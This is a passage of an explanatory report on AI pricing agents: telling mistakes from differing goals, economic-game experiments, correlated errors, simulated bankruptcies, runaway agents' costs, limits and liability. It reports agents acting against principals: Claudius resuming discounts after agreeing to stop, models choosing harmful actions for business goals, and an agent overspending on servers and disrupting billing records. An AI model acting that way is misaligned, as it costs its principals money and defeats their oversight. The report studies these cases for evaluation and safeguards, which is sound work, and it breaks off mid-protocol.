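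The principal can also be at fault. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) points out that an agent can act against its principal's wishes because it has different preferences, because it draws wrong inferences, or because the principal failed to put those wishes into words.

### Three tests

One test is to give the agent a single goal, such as maximizing profit, and drop any mention of happy customers. Suppose the most profitable price is 1.80 and the agent charged 1.60 before the change. If it now charges 1.80, it could already find the best price but was giving weight to something else. If it stays at 1.60, it may be unable to find the best price, or it may be keeping another goal despite the instruction. A profit instruction can also cause new problems. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) reports misaligned behavior that arose from a standard business instruction, without any adversarial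 set-up.

Another test is to change the circumstances and see whether the deviation always favors the same party. A slow response to drifting demand, like GPT-5's in EconEvals, hurts customers when demand falls and helps them when it rises. An agent that favored customers would charge too little in both cases. But consistently low prices could also come from a habit of naming low numbers. Making the agent a buyer would separate these explanations, because an agent with that habit would offer suppliers too little, while one that favors the other side would pay them too much.

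Researchers can also give the agent more time to reason, or a calculator. If the deviation disappears, it was probably a miscalculation. In the stocking experiments, prompting Qwen-2.5 to reflect carefully brought its orders much closer to the best ones. When GPT-4 worked out the best order correctly but then ordered less, a calculator would not have helped, because this looks more like caution than bad arithmetic. A calculator also can't correct a wrong belief about demand, because the agent would enter the wrong numbers.

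Asking an agent about its beliefs helps to tell a mistake from a different goal. *ManagerBench* (2025) examined models that chose harmful actions to reach business goals. When asked how harmful the actions were, the models gave ratings close to people's, so they had not overlooked the harm. A researcher could ask a pricing agent how many units it would sell at 1.60 and at 1.80. If the forecasts are right and the price is still too low, misjudged demand isn't the cause.

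### Litmus tests in EconEvals

Fish and colleagues built some of these checks into EconEvals. Their litmus tests give a model two conflicting goals without telling it how much each matters. In one test, the model assigns tasks to four workers for 30 periods. Workers earn more for larger tasks, and the most productive worker brings in 19 times as much revenue per unit of work as the least productive. Giving the large tasks to productive workers raises revenue but makes pay unequal. Equal pay costs the company about 30% of the highest possible revenue.

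The litmus score shows how the model trades off equal pay against revenue, from 0 if it pursues only equal pay to 1 if it pursues only revenue. A score of 0.5 could come from a model that deliberately balances the two goals, from one that pursues revenue but assigns tasks badly, or from one that pursues only revenue in half of its runs and only equal pay in the rest.

The competency score detects bad assignments. It measures how close the model comes to the best possible result when the task is rerun with just one goal, either revenue or equal pay. The reliability score detects switching between goals. It is 1 minus the standard deviation of the litmus scores across runs, so a model that alternated between the two extremes would get only 0.5. A litmus score reflects a preference only if the other two scores are high.

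| Model | Litmus | Competency | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.69 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.33 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 | 0.23 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 0.19 | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Claude 4.1 Opus was good at pursuing either goal alone, but each of its runs scored either below 0.4 or above 0.8. In some runs it mostly pursued revenue, so a principal would be wrong to read its average of 0.19 as a steady preference for equal pay. Gemini 1.5 Pro's score of 0.33 is also hard to interpret, because the model had trouble reaching either goal.

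GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview were both competent and fairly reliable, but they made very different choices. A company that cared mostly about revenue would lose nearly 30% of it by leaving the decision to GPT-4.1, even though the model could earn much more if told to. The competency scores are less impressive than they look, because simple fixed rules also score above 0.90.

Fish and colleagues also asked models to choose between $100 now and a larger amount later. The answers implied annual interest rates from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Giving the user one of 36 names barely changed the answers, but a name is a small change to a prompt, and larger changes can have a much bigger effect.

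A third litmus test measures whether agents collude on prices. Its competency check is the lone-seller task that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in all three runs. If that model charged high prices when competing with a rival, it might be either colluding or bad at pricing.

### Giving away more than necessary

*How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026) tested six models in the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money. If the other accepts, both get their shares; otherwise, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, so a proposer who expected this would offer almost nothing. People usually offer 40–50%.

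The models split sums of $10 to $10,000, either for themselves or as advisers to a person. Araujo and Uhlig also asked each model for the smallest share a responder should accept. The table shows averages across all versions of the game.

| Model | Offer | Smallest acceptable share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 7.5% | 0.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 33% | 16% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 10% |
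| Mistral 7B | 62% | 47% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68% | 36% |

Every model offered more on average than the minimum it recommended a responder accept, and two offered more than half. Araujo and Uhlig consider this generosity a feature of the models rather than an error, and suspect that it comes from training them to be helpful.

The models' explanations often suggest a mistake instead. In many, the model treated refusal as the main danger and offered more to avoid it. Mistral advised one person to keep $1 and give $9 to an AI, to maximize the chance of getting something. That would pay better than an even split only if the AI refused even splits more than 80% of the time. In other explanations, the model got the game theory wrong, for example by recommending tit-for-tat, a strategy for repeated games, in a game played once. But the researchers caution that a model's explanation may not give the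 real cause of its choice.

The models' losses didn't always benefit the other player. Araujo and Uhlig calculated how much profit the proposer missed, assuming that a person refuses any offer below 25%. When advising one person on an offer to another, GPT-5 mini missed 92% of the possible payoff and Gemma missed all of it, because they offered too little. DeepSeek missed 31% in the same situation by offering about half. The missed payoff therefore includes losses from offering too much and from offering too little, and its size depends heavily on the assumed 25%.

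The role a model played also mattered. Llama 3.3 70B offered about 90% when dividing $10 with another AI on its own behalf, but recommended offering only about 20% when advising a person, so it was able to recommend keeping most of the money. Its generosity with its own imaginary winnings is weak evidence of how it would treat a principal's money, so tests of pricing agents should make clear whose profit is at stake.

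### Equal splits that depend on the wording

*What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), a paper published by the Federal Reserve Board, uses a version of the dictator game in which the proposer keeps everything if the other player refuses the offer. The most profitable offer is therefore zero, whatever the other player does, so fear of refusal can't justify generosity.

Most of the ten models still favored offers near 50%. Cook and colleagues estimated each model's inequality aversion, which for most was higher than in typical experiments with people. The main exceptions were Gemma 3, which always offered nothing, and Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered little.

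To check that the models understood such games, the researchers gave them a variant in which the other player chooses which share to take. An even split is then the most profitable choice, and nearly all the models made it. This is a weak check, because a model that always answers "half" would pass without understanding the rules.

Some models confused the games. Phi 4 justified offering 40% in the dictator game by noting that people commonly accept offers of 40–50%, which is irrelevant when refusal costs the proposer nothing. Gemma 3 made the most profitable offer, but its reasoning contained a similar mistake. It wrote that it was betting the other player would accept something rather than nothing.

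Small changes in wording had large effects on several models. Mistral Small 3.1 recommended offering about 1% when it advised the proposer, but when it played the proposer it offered 44% in one version and 16% in another. Llama 4 Scout similarly recommended about 1% as an adviser and offered around 45% as the proposer.

The researchers then disguised the game as currency trading. A trader can offer a buyer a discount, but gets the full market price if the buyer refuses. The best discount is zero, for the same reason as before, and both Llama 4 models chose it. The other models generally moved towards zero. Cook and colleagues think the disguise works partly because the models no longer recall academic studies of the original game.

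This result could be a mistake if the models were repeating a familiar answer to the wrong question. It could also reflect a preference that depends on the relationship, since people also tend to give less to strangers than to people they feel close to. In either case, a principal can't assume that an agent that shares generously in a laboratory game will also offer customers generous prices. The agent may set very different prices when asked to "share the gains fairly with the buyer" than when asked to "choose a discount rate".

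Giving the models a character to play had much less effect. The choice of character explained about 65% of the variation in Gemma 3's offers, but at most 6% of the variation for any other model tested. A model playing an accountant, for example, offered 45% and justified the offer in accounting terms.

### Are the choices coherent enough to be preferences?

If an agent prefers A to B and B to C but also C to A, it has no stable preference among them that a principal could measure or correct. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested twelve models for this and other inconsistencies. The models repeatedly chose between investments with different average returns and risks, and had to answer with a single letter.

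All twelve models favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk than the alternative. When two choices implied a third, the models made it in 86–100% of cases. All were averse to risk, but how strongly varied almost fourfold among them.

The models were much less consistent when details that should not have mattered changed. When both options were identical, most models strongly favored one position in the list, usually the first. Adding a clearly worse third option also changed how strongly they preferred one of the original two. GPT-4o's average score on this check corresponds to a more than fivefold change in the odds of choosing one over the other. These problems mainly affect close decisions. An agent choosing between two almost equally profitable prices might pick whichever is listed first, which a researcher can detect by reversing the order.

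Coherent choices don't rule out a mistake. An agent that always underestimates demand by the same amount can rank prices consistently and still charge too little. The models in this study also had to answer without reasoning first, whereas pricing agents can usually reason before they answer.

But reasoning doesn't necessarily make choices more coherent. In a second experiment, Cook and colleagues had models accept or reject job offers, and Phi 4's reasoning versions behaved less coherently than the ordinary one. Almost all the models sometimes accepted a permanent wage below their unemployment benefit, which is a mistake however impatient the worker is. Where the researchers could estimate a model's patience, the estimate generally implied that a payment one day later was worth 20–80% as much. Even at 80%, a payment ten days away would be worth 11% of its value today. Miscalculation seems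 a more likely explanation than such extreme impatience.

Retraining can change a stable but unwanted preference. Buchanan and Foster trained a small Llama model to have a chosen level of risk aversion, and its choices in new problems closely matched the target. The training also nearly eliminated the model's tendency to favor one identical option over another, so the same training can change a preference and correct a mistake.

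### An agent that discounts for anyone who asks

Suppose a mug costs a shop $8, and the shop's agent sells it for $12 but takes 10% off whenever a customer asks. The discount costs the shop $1.20, or 30% of its profit on the mug. It could still be worthwhile if the customer might otherwise leave. If the customer would certainly buy at the lower price, the discount raises expected profit when the chance of a sale at $12 is below 70%.

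A researcher could tell the agent that profit is its only goal, and that this customer will buy at $12 anyway and never come back. The agent would then have no reason to offer a discount for fear of losing the sale, just as a player in the dictator game has no reason to be generous for fear of refusal. The researcher could also have a supplier ask for more money and a manager ask for a higher price, and show the agent the profit with and without each concession.

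| What happens | Likely explanation | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Discounts stop when the customer is certain to buy | The agent overestimated the risk of losing sales | Better sales data |
| Discounts stop when the agent sees the lost profit | It had not worked out the cost | A profit check before every offer |
| Discounts continue, and the agent also gives in to suppliers and managers | It defers to whoever is asking | Prices that it can't change during a conversation |
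| Discounts continue, but only customers get concessions | It gives weight to customers' benefit | A fixed discount limit, retraining or another model |

Nobody has run this full experiment, but earlier results support more than one explanation. The agent that planned a ruinous happy hour cancelled it after calculating the loss, so it probably hadn't worked out the cost beforehand. But Claudius resumed its discounts within days of agreeing to end them. In the T-shirt experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave in to a suggested price of $160 far more often than to one of $10, which looks more like deference than concern for buyers. Those suggestions came from colleagues and advisers, though, so the model might respond differently to customers.

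Training for helpfulness makes a mistake even harder to tell from a different goal. Developers train models on people's judgments of the models' answers, and people often like an assistant that agrees to their requests. An agent trained this way may grant discounts without weighing the customer's benefit against profit. Its bias resembles a goal in consistently favoring the person asking, but a reminder about profit can sometimes stop it, as it might correct a mistake. Araujo and Uhlig suspect that such training makes models generous, as do Cook and colleagues, but neither team compared the same models before and after it.

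A mistake is also hard to tell from a different goal when the principal hasn't decided how much profit to give up for goodwill. An agent told to be profitable and friendly has to choose the balance itself, so a discount its principal dislikes may be neither a miscalculation nor disobedience. *Should I State or Should I Show?* suggests that examples of the principal's own choices can help when wishes are hard to put into words. A shop owner could give the agent a list of past discount requests that shows which ones the owner granted.

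## Whether pricing errors are dangerous when the agent's goals are sound

When an agent's goals are sound, a bad price usually costs its principal some profit, which is a reason to check the agent's work but hardly a danger. Anyone who calls such errors dangerous has to defend five further claims:

1. Agents act without anyone reviewing each decision.
2. Their errors lean the same way, so the losses add up.
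3. Firms that use the same model make the same errors at the same time.
4. The losses reach people who never chose to delegate, or grow too fast for anyone to reverse them.
5. The safeguards that firms already have miss these errors.

Each claim is true of some businesses and false of others.

### Whether anyone checks

Many firms use agents that can act on their own, but it is unclear how many of the agents' decisions a person checks first. WitnessAI, which sells AI security software, surveyed decision-makers at large firms and found that 70% were using or piloting such agents (Lagonsin, 2026, *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds*). A firm that is only piloting an agent may check everything the agent does. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) cites surveys in which only one business in five had a mature way of governing autonomous agents, but about 60% of business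 leaders had slowed adoption because they worried about errors.

Whether a business can review all of its agent's prices depends more on how many products it sells than on how cautious it is. At one minute per product, reviewing 10,000 prices takes 167 hours, so a retailer that changes its prices daily can check only a sample. A café owner with 30 items on the menu can check them all in half an hour.

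### People make errors too

Within a given market, agents' errors tend to be in the same direction, such as the low reserve prices in the auctions and the discounts that customers talked Claudius into giving. But people who set prices are biased too, and delegating does harm only if the agent decides worse than whoever decided before.

In some standard tests, models decide better than people. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three psychology tasks, with 120 people per task. In the Iowa Gambling Task, players draw cards from four decks. Two decks offer bigger immediate rewards but pay less in the long run, and players must learn this by drawing. All five models chose the better decks more often than people did, and four came close to the results of two well-known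 statistical strategies.

In the Cambridge Gambling Task, a coin is hidden in one of ten red and blue boxes. Players see how many boxes are of each color, guess the color of the box with the coin and decide how much to bet. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than people, GPT-4o scored about the same, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which made very small bets, scored lower. Most models also beat people at the Wisconsin Card Sorting Task, in which players work out a hidden rule for matching cards.

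None of these tasks involves prices, and an agent can score well on them while betting in a way that would ruin a business. o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% of what they had whether their chance of winning was 60% or 90%, while people bet about 25% at the weaker odds and more as the odds improved. Large bets raise the expected score. But if a firm five times stakes 90% of its capital on a 60% chance of doubling the stake, it has a 92% chance of losing at least once, and a single loss leaves it with a tenth of what it had before that bet.

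The comparison with people also covers only one decision-maker at a time. Ten copies of one model setting prices in ten shops would share the same biases, whereas ten people would have different ones.

### When many firms share a model

Agents that run on the same model can add surprisingly little to one another. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026), agents answered yes-or-no forecasting questions, and the errors of two agents on the same model had an average correlation of 0.68. If n agents have errors with a correlation of r, they are worth

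n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent forecasters. For ten agents and a correlation of 0.68, this gives 1.4, and no number of further agents would bring it to 1.5. Ten honest agents trading in a prediction market were right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for one agent on its own.

The same arithmetic applies to orders. Suppose 100 shops in a city order bread, and each order is typically 20% too high or too low. If the errors are independent, they nearly cancel, and the city's total order is typically off by 2%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.68, the total is typically off by about 16%. When the total is that much too low, people who have never heard of the agents find the shelves empty. The real correlation would probably be lower, because each shop's agent would have that shop's own sales data.

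Firms can partly reduce the problem by using different models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of several hundred models to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company made the same errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

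*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even closer agreement among models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, whose errors on 568 forecasting questions had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82. But this measure overstates how far the models share faults, because two sensible forecasters who independently gave an unlikely event a 10% chance would have identical errors if it happened.

A firm may choose the common model even if everyone would be better off with variety. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarizes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which a shared scoring rule looks best to each decision-maker but leaves society worse off than separate, less precise judgments would. But Kim and colleagues cite a model by Raghavan in which a firm can gain by choosing a different language model from its competitors, even if it is less accurate.

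All this evidence comes from forecasts, exam questions and job applications. Pricing agents with different products, customers and instructions might agree much less.

### Undercutting until sellers go bankrupt

In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) built a market in which agents' prices bankrupted most of the sellers. Five firms sell the same product for 365 days. Each starts with $500, pays $1 per unit and $2 a day in overheads, and leaves permanently if its cash falls below zero. About 30 customers arrive each day, and each looks at a few randomly chosen firms and buys from the cheapest. Every day, the agents see some of their rivals' latest prices and their own recent results, then set a price and order stock.

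If the firms split the customers evenly, each sells six units a day and breaks even at a price of about $1.33. The table shows the results when each customer compared three firms. Karten and colleagues ran the market three times with each model.

| Model | Firms that went bankrupt | Final price as a multiple of unit cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 3.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 1.94 |

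The Gemini firms undercut one another until they were selling below cost, and 13 of the 15 went bankrupt. With only two survivors across three runs, at least one market ended with no sellers. The survivors raised their prices to more than three times cost, so customers gained from the price war only while it lasted.

Karten and colleagues then told some or all of the five firms to keep their prices above cost, including overheads, whatever their rivals did. This worked well when each customer saw only one firm, where instructing three firms kept failures to at most 20% of all firms with every model. When customers compared three firms, Gemini's bankruptcy rate fell to 7%, but only once all five firms had the instruction. GPT-5.4's rate rose above 80% when three firms had it. When customers compared all five firms, at least 65% of firms failed with every model, even if all of them had the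 instruction.

A firm can go bankrupt without having set a bad price. If customers see all the prices, the cheapest firm gets every sale, and the others still have overheads to pay. Real firms are also usually less fragile than these simulated ones. The published profit formula deducts 5% of each firm's cash in every period, so a firm that sold nothing would run out of money after 51 days, compared with about 250 without the deduction.

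In a real market, two things would limit the damage, neither of which can happen in Agent Bazaar. An owner whose agent sold below cost would notice the losses and step in, and new sellers would arrive once the surviving firms charged three times cost. But the owner may step in too late to save competitors, which have to match the ruinous price or lose their customers. Karten and colleagues found that one firm's pricing can also help its competitors. When they trained a small model to hold its price, 68% of the untrained firms competing with it survived, compared with none before.

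### Who bears the cost of a wrong price

An owner can learn only from losses big enough to notice, and a pricing error can affect customers a lot while barely reducing the seller's profit. Suppose a retailer sells $10 million of goods a day at the best prices and keeps a quarter of that after paying for the goods. Each 1% added to the original prices reduces unit sales by 4% of their original level. The table shows what happens if an agent gets all the prices wrong. A customer's benefit is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.

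| Error in all prices | Change in the retailer's daily profit | Change in customers' daily benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 10% too low | −$400,000 | +$1,200,000 |
| 1% too low | −$4,000 | +$102,000 |
| 1% too high | −$4,000 | −$98,000 |
| 10% too high | −$400,000 | −$800,000 |

Someone would soon notice a 10% pricing error. If the retailer's net profit is normally 3% of sales, or $300,000 a day, the error would turn it into a loss. But small price changes barely affect profit near the most profitable price, so overcharging by 1% costs customers almost 25 times as much as it costs the retailer. The owner would see little in the accounts to suggest a mistake.

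If one retailer overcharges, some of its customers can go elsewhere. But if all the retailers in a town use the same model and overcharge together, customers have nowhere cheaper to go, and the retailers may even earn more than before. The simple pricing programs that left rivals out of their demand estimates profited from one another's errors in this way. When this happens, the owners have no losses from which to learn of the error.

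For a small shop, the percentages might be similar, but the amounts are trivial. The Stockholm café initially took in about $240 a day. With the same demand pattern, a 10% overcharge would cost the café about $10 a day and its customers about $19. The café's principal can lose at most roughly what it put in, unless the agent can borrow or sign contracts.

Procurement errors cost more than pricing errors because a seller loses little profit when its price is slightly off the optimum, while a buyer loses everything it overpays. An agent that overpays by 5% on $1 million of supplies loses $50,000, and a long contract can repeat the loss for years. Buying agents also have to avoid fraud. In a second Agent Bazaar market, agents bought used cars from 12 sellers, some of which were false identities run by one fraudster. When nine of the 12 were false, the false sellers took 10–17% of revenue. The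 agents avoided most of the fraud, but partly by buying less, and they made little systematic use of the sellers' reputation scores.

Lending errors take longest to appear. A lender that charges one percentage point too little for the risk on $100 million of three-year, fixed-rate loans, with all the principal due at the end, loses about $1 million a year. It may not find out until borrowers stop paying. Unlike a shop, which can change a price the next morning, it can't reprice the loans it has already made.

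Loan applicants can also lose if lenders share a model. Kim and colleagues simulated a similar problem in hiring, where each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms had ranked applicants at random, 0.3% would have gone without an interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got no interview. Some of them were presumably weak candidates whom any sensible firm would reject, especially as all the firms were filling the same job. Kim and colleagues also cite an argument that shared models can help applicants on average, because firms still hire about the same number of people. That argument is weaker for credit, because lenders that are all too pessimistic can lend less.

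### Losses that outrun their owners

Some agents have lost money faster than a person could notice. One case, a $50,000 bill, comes from Mandiant's *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Google's security specialists, and is recounted in Pogorelec (2026), *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, and Churchill (2026), *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*. No attacker was involved. A financial services company had an agent look for discrepancies in its accounts. The agent came across a corrupted empty field, and the tool it used to format the record failed. The agent kept trying to fix the record and made more than 15,000 paid requests in under an hour, at over $3 each. It could also write directly to the company's billing databases, and it disrupted live transactions.

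InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* (2026) describes a smaller case that took a day. An operator gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline for scanning a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five powerful servers, then duplicated the setup several times. The operator found out when Amazon charged the card $6,531.30, later reduced to $1,894. Community members estimated that a $5-a-month server could have done the job.

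Once an agent has sent money to a stranger, its owner can't negotiate the amount. Finder's *What happens to your money* (2026) describes Lobstar Wilde, a trading bot that meant to send someone on X a small tip but sent its entire holdings. The bot reported that these were worth about $250,000 in cryptocurrency. Its instructions included "make no mistakes", and it had been live for less than three days.

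In all three cases the agent was trying to do its job. But none of them involved a price, and the money came mainly from the people who had deployed the agents. The cases are evidence that agents' errors can cause losses quickly, but not that pricing errors usually do. A seller loses money on a bad price only as fast as customers buy, so the owner of a quiet shop has days to react. An online seller has less time, because bargain hunters or their agents could buy all the stock soon after a price fell below cost.

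### Whether better models would help

Models are getting better at pricing, as the rising scores in EconEvals show, so agents should make fewer large errors. But greater general ability doesn't guarantee this. Karten and colleagues scored 20 models on how well their markets worked, and size did not predict the score. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model scored 0.57, while a Gemma model almost four times as large scored 0.35. If the pattern Kim and colleagues found also holds for prices, the errors that remain in better models will be more alike.

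Targeted training had a larger effect. Karten and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model in the simulated markets, and it reached the highest score, 0.79, compared with 0.60 for Sonnet 4.6. But their score measures welfare by how many firms survive and leaves out what customers pay, so a cartel that kept every firm in business at a steady, high price could also score well. In the training runs, prices settled near $2.00, well above the $1.33 at which five firms can break even.

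Better pricing can be bad for customers. When agents underpriced in Visa's Bazaar, their customers kept money that more skilled agents would have taken as profit. Skill also makes collusive prices easier to sustain, since an agent has to find a profitable high price and avoid undercutting it by accident. An agent that prices badly loses money for its principal, but its mistakes can also break up collusion that hurts customers.

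An agent can leave calculations to a program. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026) describes an investment system in which 21 agents each propose a portfolio. The paper warns that if all the agents run on one model, their apparent variety may amount to "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and combining them with fixed optimization programs. The agents already call such programs, so their shared errors arise mainly when the models judge the results.

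An optimizer removes a pricing agent's arithmetic errors and its bias toward round numbers, but it does not correct a wrong belief about demand. It is safer to have a program estimate demand from the sales records too, as did the fixed strategy that outearned every model in Business Arena. However, firms that all bought the same program would share its errors, just as firms using the same model would share that model's errors.

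### Limits that would stop a bad decision

A price limit works best when software enforces it. Karten and colleagues put their price floor in the agents' instructions, and Andon Labs found that agents gave discounts even when it had told them not to. If software rejects any price below cost, customers cannot talk the agent into one, although someone has to enter the right cost. A daily limit on price changes gives weak protection, because an agent that can raise a price by 1% a day can double it in 70 days. The limit should instead be set relative to a price that a person has approved, though no ordinary limit would catch the retailer's 1% overcharge.

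Spending caps often fail because they act too late. InfoQ reports that Amazon's budget controls rely on cost data that can lag by up to 24 hours. At the runaway accounting agent's rate of spending, a day's delay would mean a bill of at least $1.2 million. Tom's Hardware's *Google Cloud customer wakes up to $18,000+ bill despite $7 budget* describes a customer whose $1,400 spending cap also failed. An attacker caused that bill, but an agent's mistake could exceed a slow cap in the same way.

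Churchill argues that software should check a limit before every paid action and halt the agent when the limit is reached. If the accounting agent had stopped after 200 requests, the bill would have been under $700. InfoQ recommends blocking expensive server types and sending an alert when an agent tries to start one, because the cloud provider logs that action within minutes.

A spending cap won't stop an agent from selling too cheaply, because the agent spends nothing when it sells. A seller can instead limit how many units the agent sells at a new price before a person reviews it. If the limit is 100 units, a price $5 below cost can lose no more than $500 before the review.

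Approval thresholds miss small errors that repeat. If a person approves only purchases over $80, an agent can overpay by $5 on each of 1,000 smaller orders and lose $5,000 without needing approval. The threshold should also apply to the running total. The simplest protection is to give the agent only as much money as its principal can afford to lose. At Robinhood, one of five investment platforms that Finder reviewed, trading agents use a separate account that the customer funds for them.

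### Who is liable

The principal usually pays for an agent's mistakes. All five platforms put the risk of an agent's investment decisions on the customer, and the US fund that protects investors when a broker fails does not cover losses from bad trades. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes the same arrangement for agents in general, where the user pays in advance and bears the consequences if something goes wrong.

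One proposed standard would have a third party hold the agent's fee until someone had verified the work. If an agent had to handle the user's money first, its provider could also put up collateral, and an underwriter could charge a premium and promise to repay certain losses. These protections would suit a botched currency exchange, but they would be hard to apply to a price that was 3% too high, because nobody can verify the error without a demand curve.

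Insurers face a further difficulty if many agents make the same error. With 1,000 independent policies that each have a 1% chance of a claim each year, an insurer can expect around ten claims a year. If one faulty model update affects all the policyholders, the insurer could get 1,000 claims at once. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, most of the risk from agents currently falls under existing business policies whose prices don't account for it.

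When an agent harms someone else, its principal may be liable on several grounds. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, list negligence in choosing the agent, negligence in supervising it, and vicarious liability, under which a principal is responsible for what its agent does on the job. Suppliers could also be liable for a defective product. Courts have yet to settle how far rules made for human agents apply to language models. Gabison and Xian point out that a language model can't consent to a relationship with a principal as a person does.

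Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue more optimistically that existing law, limits built into software and better training can handle most of the problems. Air Canada was held liable after its chatbot promised a customer a price that the airline had not wanted to offer. The head of another company honored the wrong prices his software had quoted and kept testing it for further errors. Lichtenberg (2026), in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?*, reports that FINRA, which oversees US brokers, has warned them about agents that exceed the authority a user meant to give.

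These rules work best for broken promises and unauthorized payments, which have an identifiable victim and a sum to repay. A shopper who pays 1% too much because of an agent's mistake generally has no claim, since sellers can normally set their own prices. Liability therefore gives a principal little reason to look for pricing errors that don't show up in its accounts.

### When the argument holds

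The argument that pricing errors are dangerous is weakest for a single shop that has competitors, a price floor in its software and a fixed budget. The agent may lose the whole budget, but the owner chose that risk, and customers can buy elsewhere.

The case for danger is much stronger when a pricing service runs one model for most of the supermarkets in a region. If the model slightly overestimates what people will pay, every store overcharges, shoppers have few alternatives, and the stores' profits hold steady or rise. The prices stay within any reasonable limit, so they trigger no alarm. Lenders that share a model are in a similar position, except that they eventually lose money themselves, years after they could have changed the terms.

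Speed can make even a single agent dangerous, but only if the agent can spend money, sign contracts or change records without a limit that takes effect before each action. Firms can add such a limit today, whichever model they use. A 1% error shared across agents is harder to deal with because someone has to measure it first.

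## How to measure whether an agent is fit to set prices

Earlier results suggest that a test of pricing agents should measure more than sales, because counting only sales would have rewarded agents that charged too little. The test should also include unfamiliar numbers, because agents could have done well on familiar ones by recalling answers.

### Features of a good test

A test should compare the agent's profit with the highest profit available in the same market, because a balance of $10,000 could be good or bad depending on what a perfect seller would have earned.

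That maximum is harder to define when rivals react. In Bazaar, an agent that competes hard makes its rivals cut their prices, which lowers the profit that even a perfect seller could earn. At default settings, Claude Opus 4.6 earned more than Gemini 3.1 Pro ($2,769 against $2,614) but a smaller share of its own maximum (29.5% against 31.0%). When Ahmed and colleagues recalculated the maximum with the same typical rival offers for every model, Opus had the larger share (29.3% against 27.6%). A test with rivals should therefore report profit in money as well as the share.

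The test should also show whether prices were too high or too low. *RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) simulated a supermarket with 96 products and estimated the most profitable price for each. GPT-5.5 came closer to these prices than six other models, but was still off by 17.9% on average. This average ignores the direction of the errors. If GPT-5.5 overcharged for everything, its principal could lower all the prices, but that would not help if some prices were already too low.

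Evaluators should run each model several times and report every run. Zhang and colleagues report only each model's best run, so a lucky run can raise a model's score. If results follow a bell curve, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean.

The agent's results should also be compared with those of a baseline that has the same information. Bichler and colleagues found that language model agents earned more than standard learning algorithms, but this advantage largely disappeared against algorithms that used rivals' prices to work out what other prices would have earned. A researcher who tested only against the slower, standard algorithms would have overrated the agents. RetailBench puts the agents at a disadvantage because its baseline, a fixed policy, had access to data that they could not see. The policy finished with a net worth of $131,510, compared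 with $24,351 for GPT-5.5.

People are also a useful baseline, although the first Vending-Bench had only one human player. Another is an agent that leaves demand estimates and price calculations to an optimizer. An agent that can run code may still price badly. In RetailBench, GPT-5.5 made about 90 of its 107 daily tool calls through programs it wrote, yet its prices were far off.

Demand should change without warning during the test, because an agent can do well in a stable market by finding one good price and keeping it. The test should also report the worst run separately, because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe 1% of the time would have a good average. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score for this reason.

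Finally, the agent's prices should respond correctly to its instructions. Keppo and colleagues checked this by varying how much they told their agents to value future profit. Pairs of agents told to value only present profit charged roughly the Nash price, while pairs told to be patient charged 22% more.

None of the four benchmarks in the table has all the features of a good test.

| Feature | EconEvals | Bazaar | RetailBench | Vending-Bench 2 |
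|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best price known | Yes, every period | Yes, for each customer and round | Estimated | No |
| Profit as a share of the maximum | Yes | Yes | No, only a comparison with a fixed policy | No, only a rough estimate of a strong result |
| Direction of errors | Visible in the price records | Underpricing only | No | No |
| Runs per model | 12 markets per level | Usually 10 | Best run only | 5 |
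| Baseline | No separate pricing agent | Two learning algorithms | Policy with extra information | None in the score |
| Changes in demand | Steady drift or cycles | Sudden change in tastes | News, reviews | Season, weather |
| Worst run | Not in the main score | Not in the main score | No | Not in the main score |

In Bazaar, the regret from lost sales includes losses from prices that were too high and from products that customers didn't want, so it does not measure overpricing alone.

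### A worked protocol

The one-seller logit market could provide a simple test. The protocol below is an illustration, not an established standard.

1. Replace the usual marginal cost of 1 with 0.45, 1.13 and 1.72. The best prices are then about 1.66, 1.84 and 2.12.
2. Run each version in two currency units, multiplying all money amounts by 3.7 in the second. The best prices there are about 6.15, 6.83 and 7.85.
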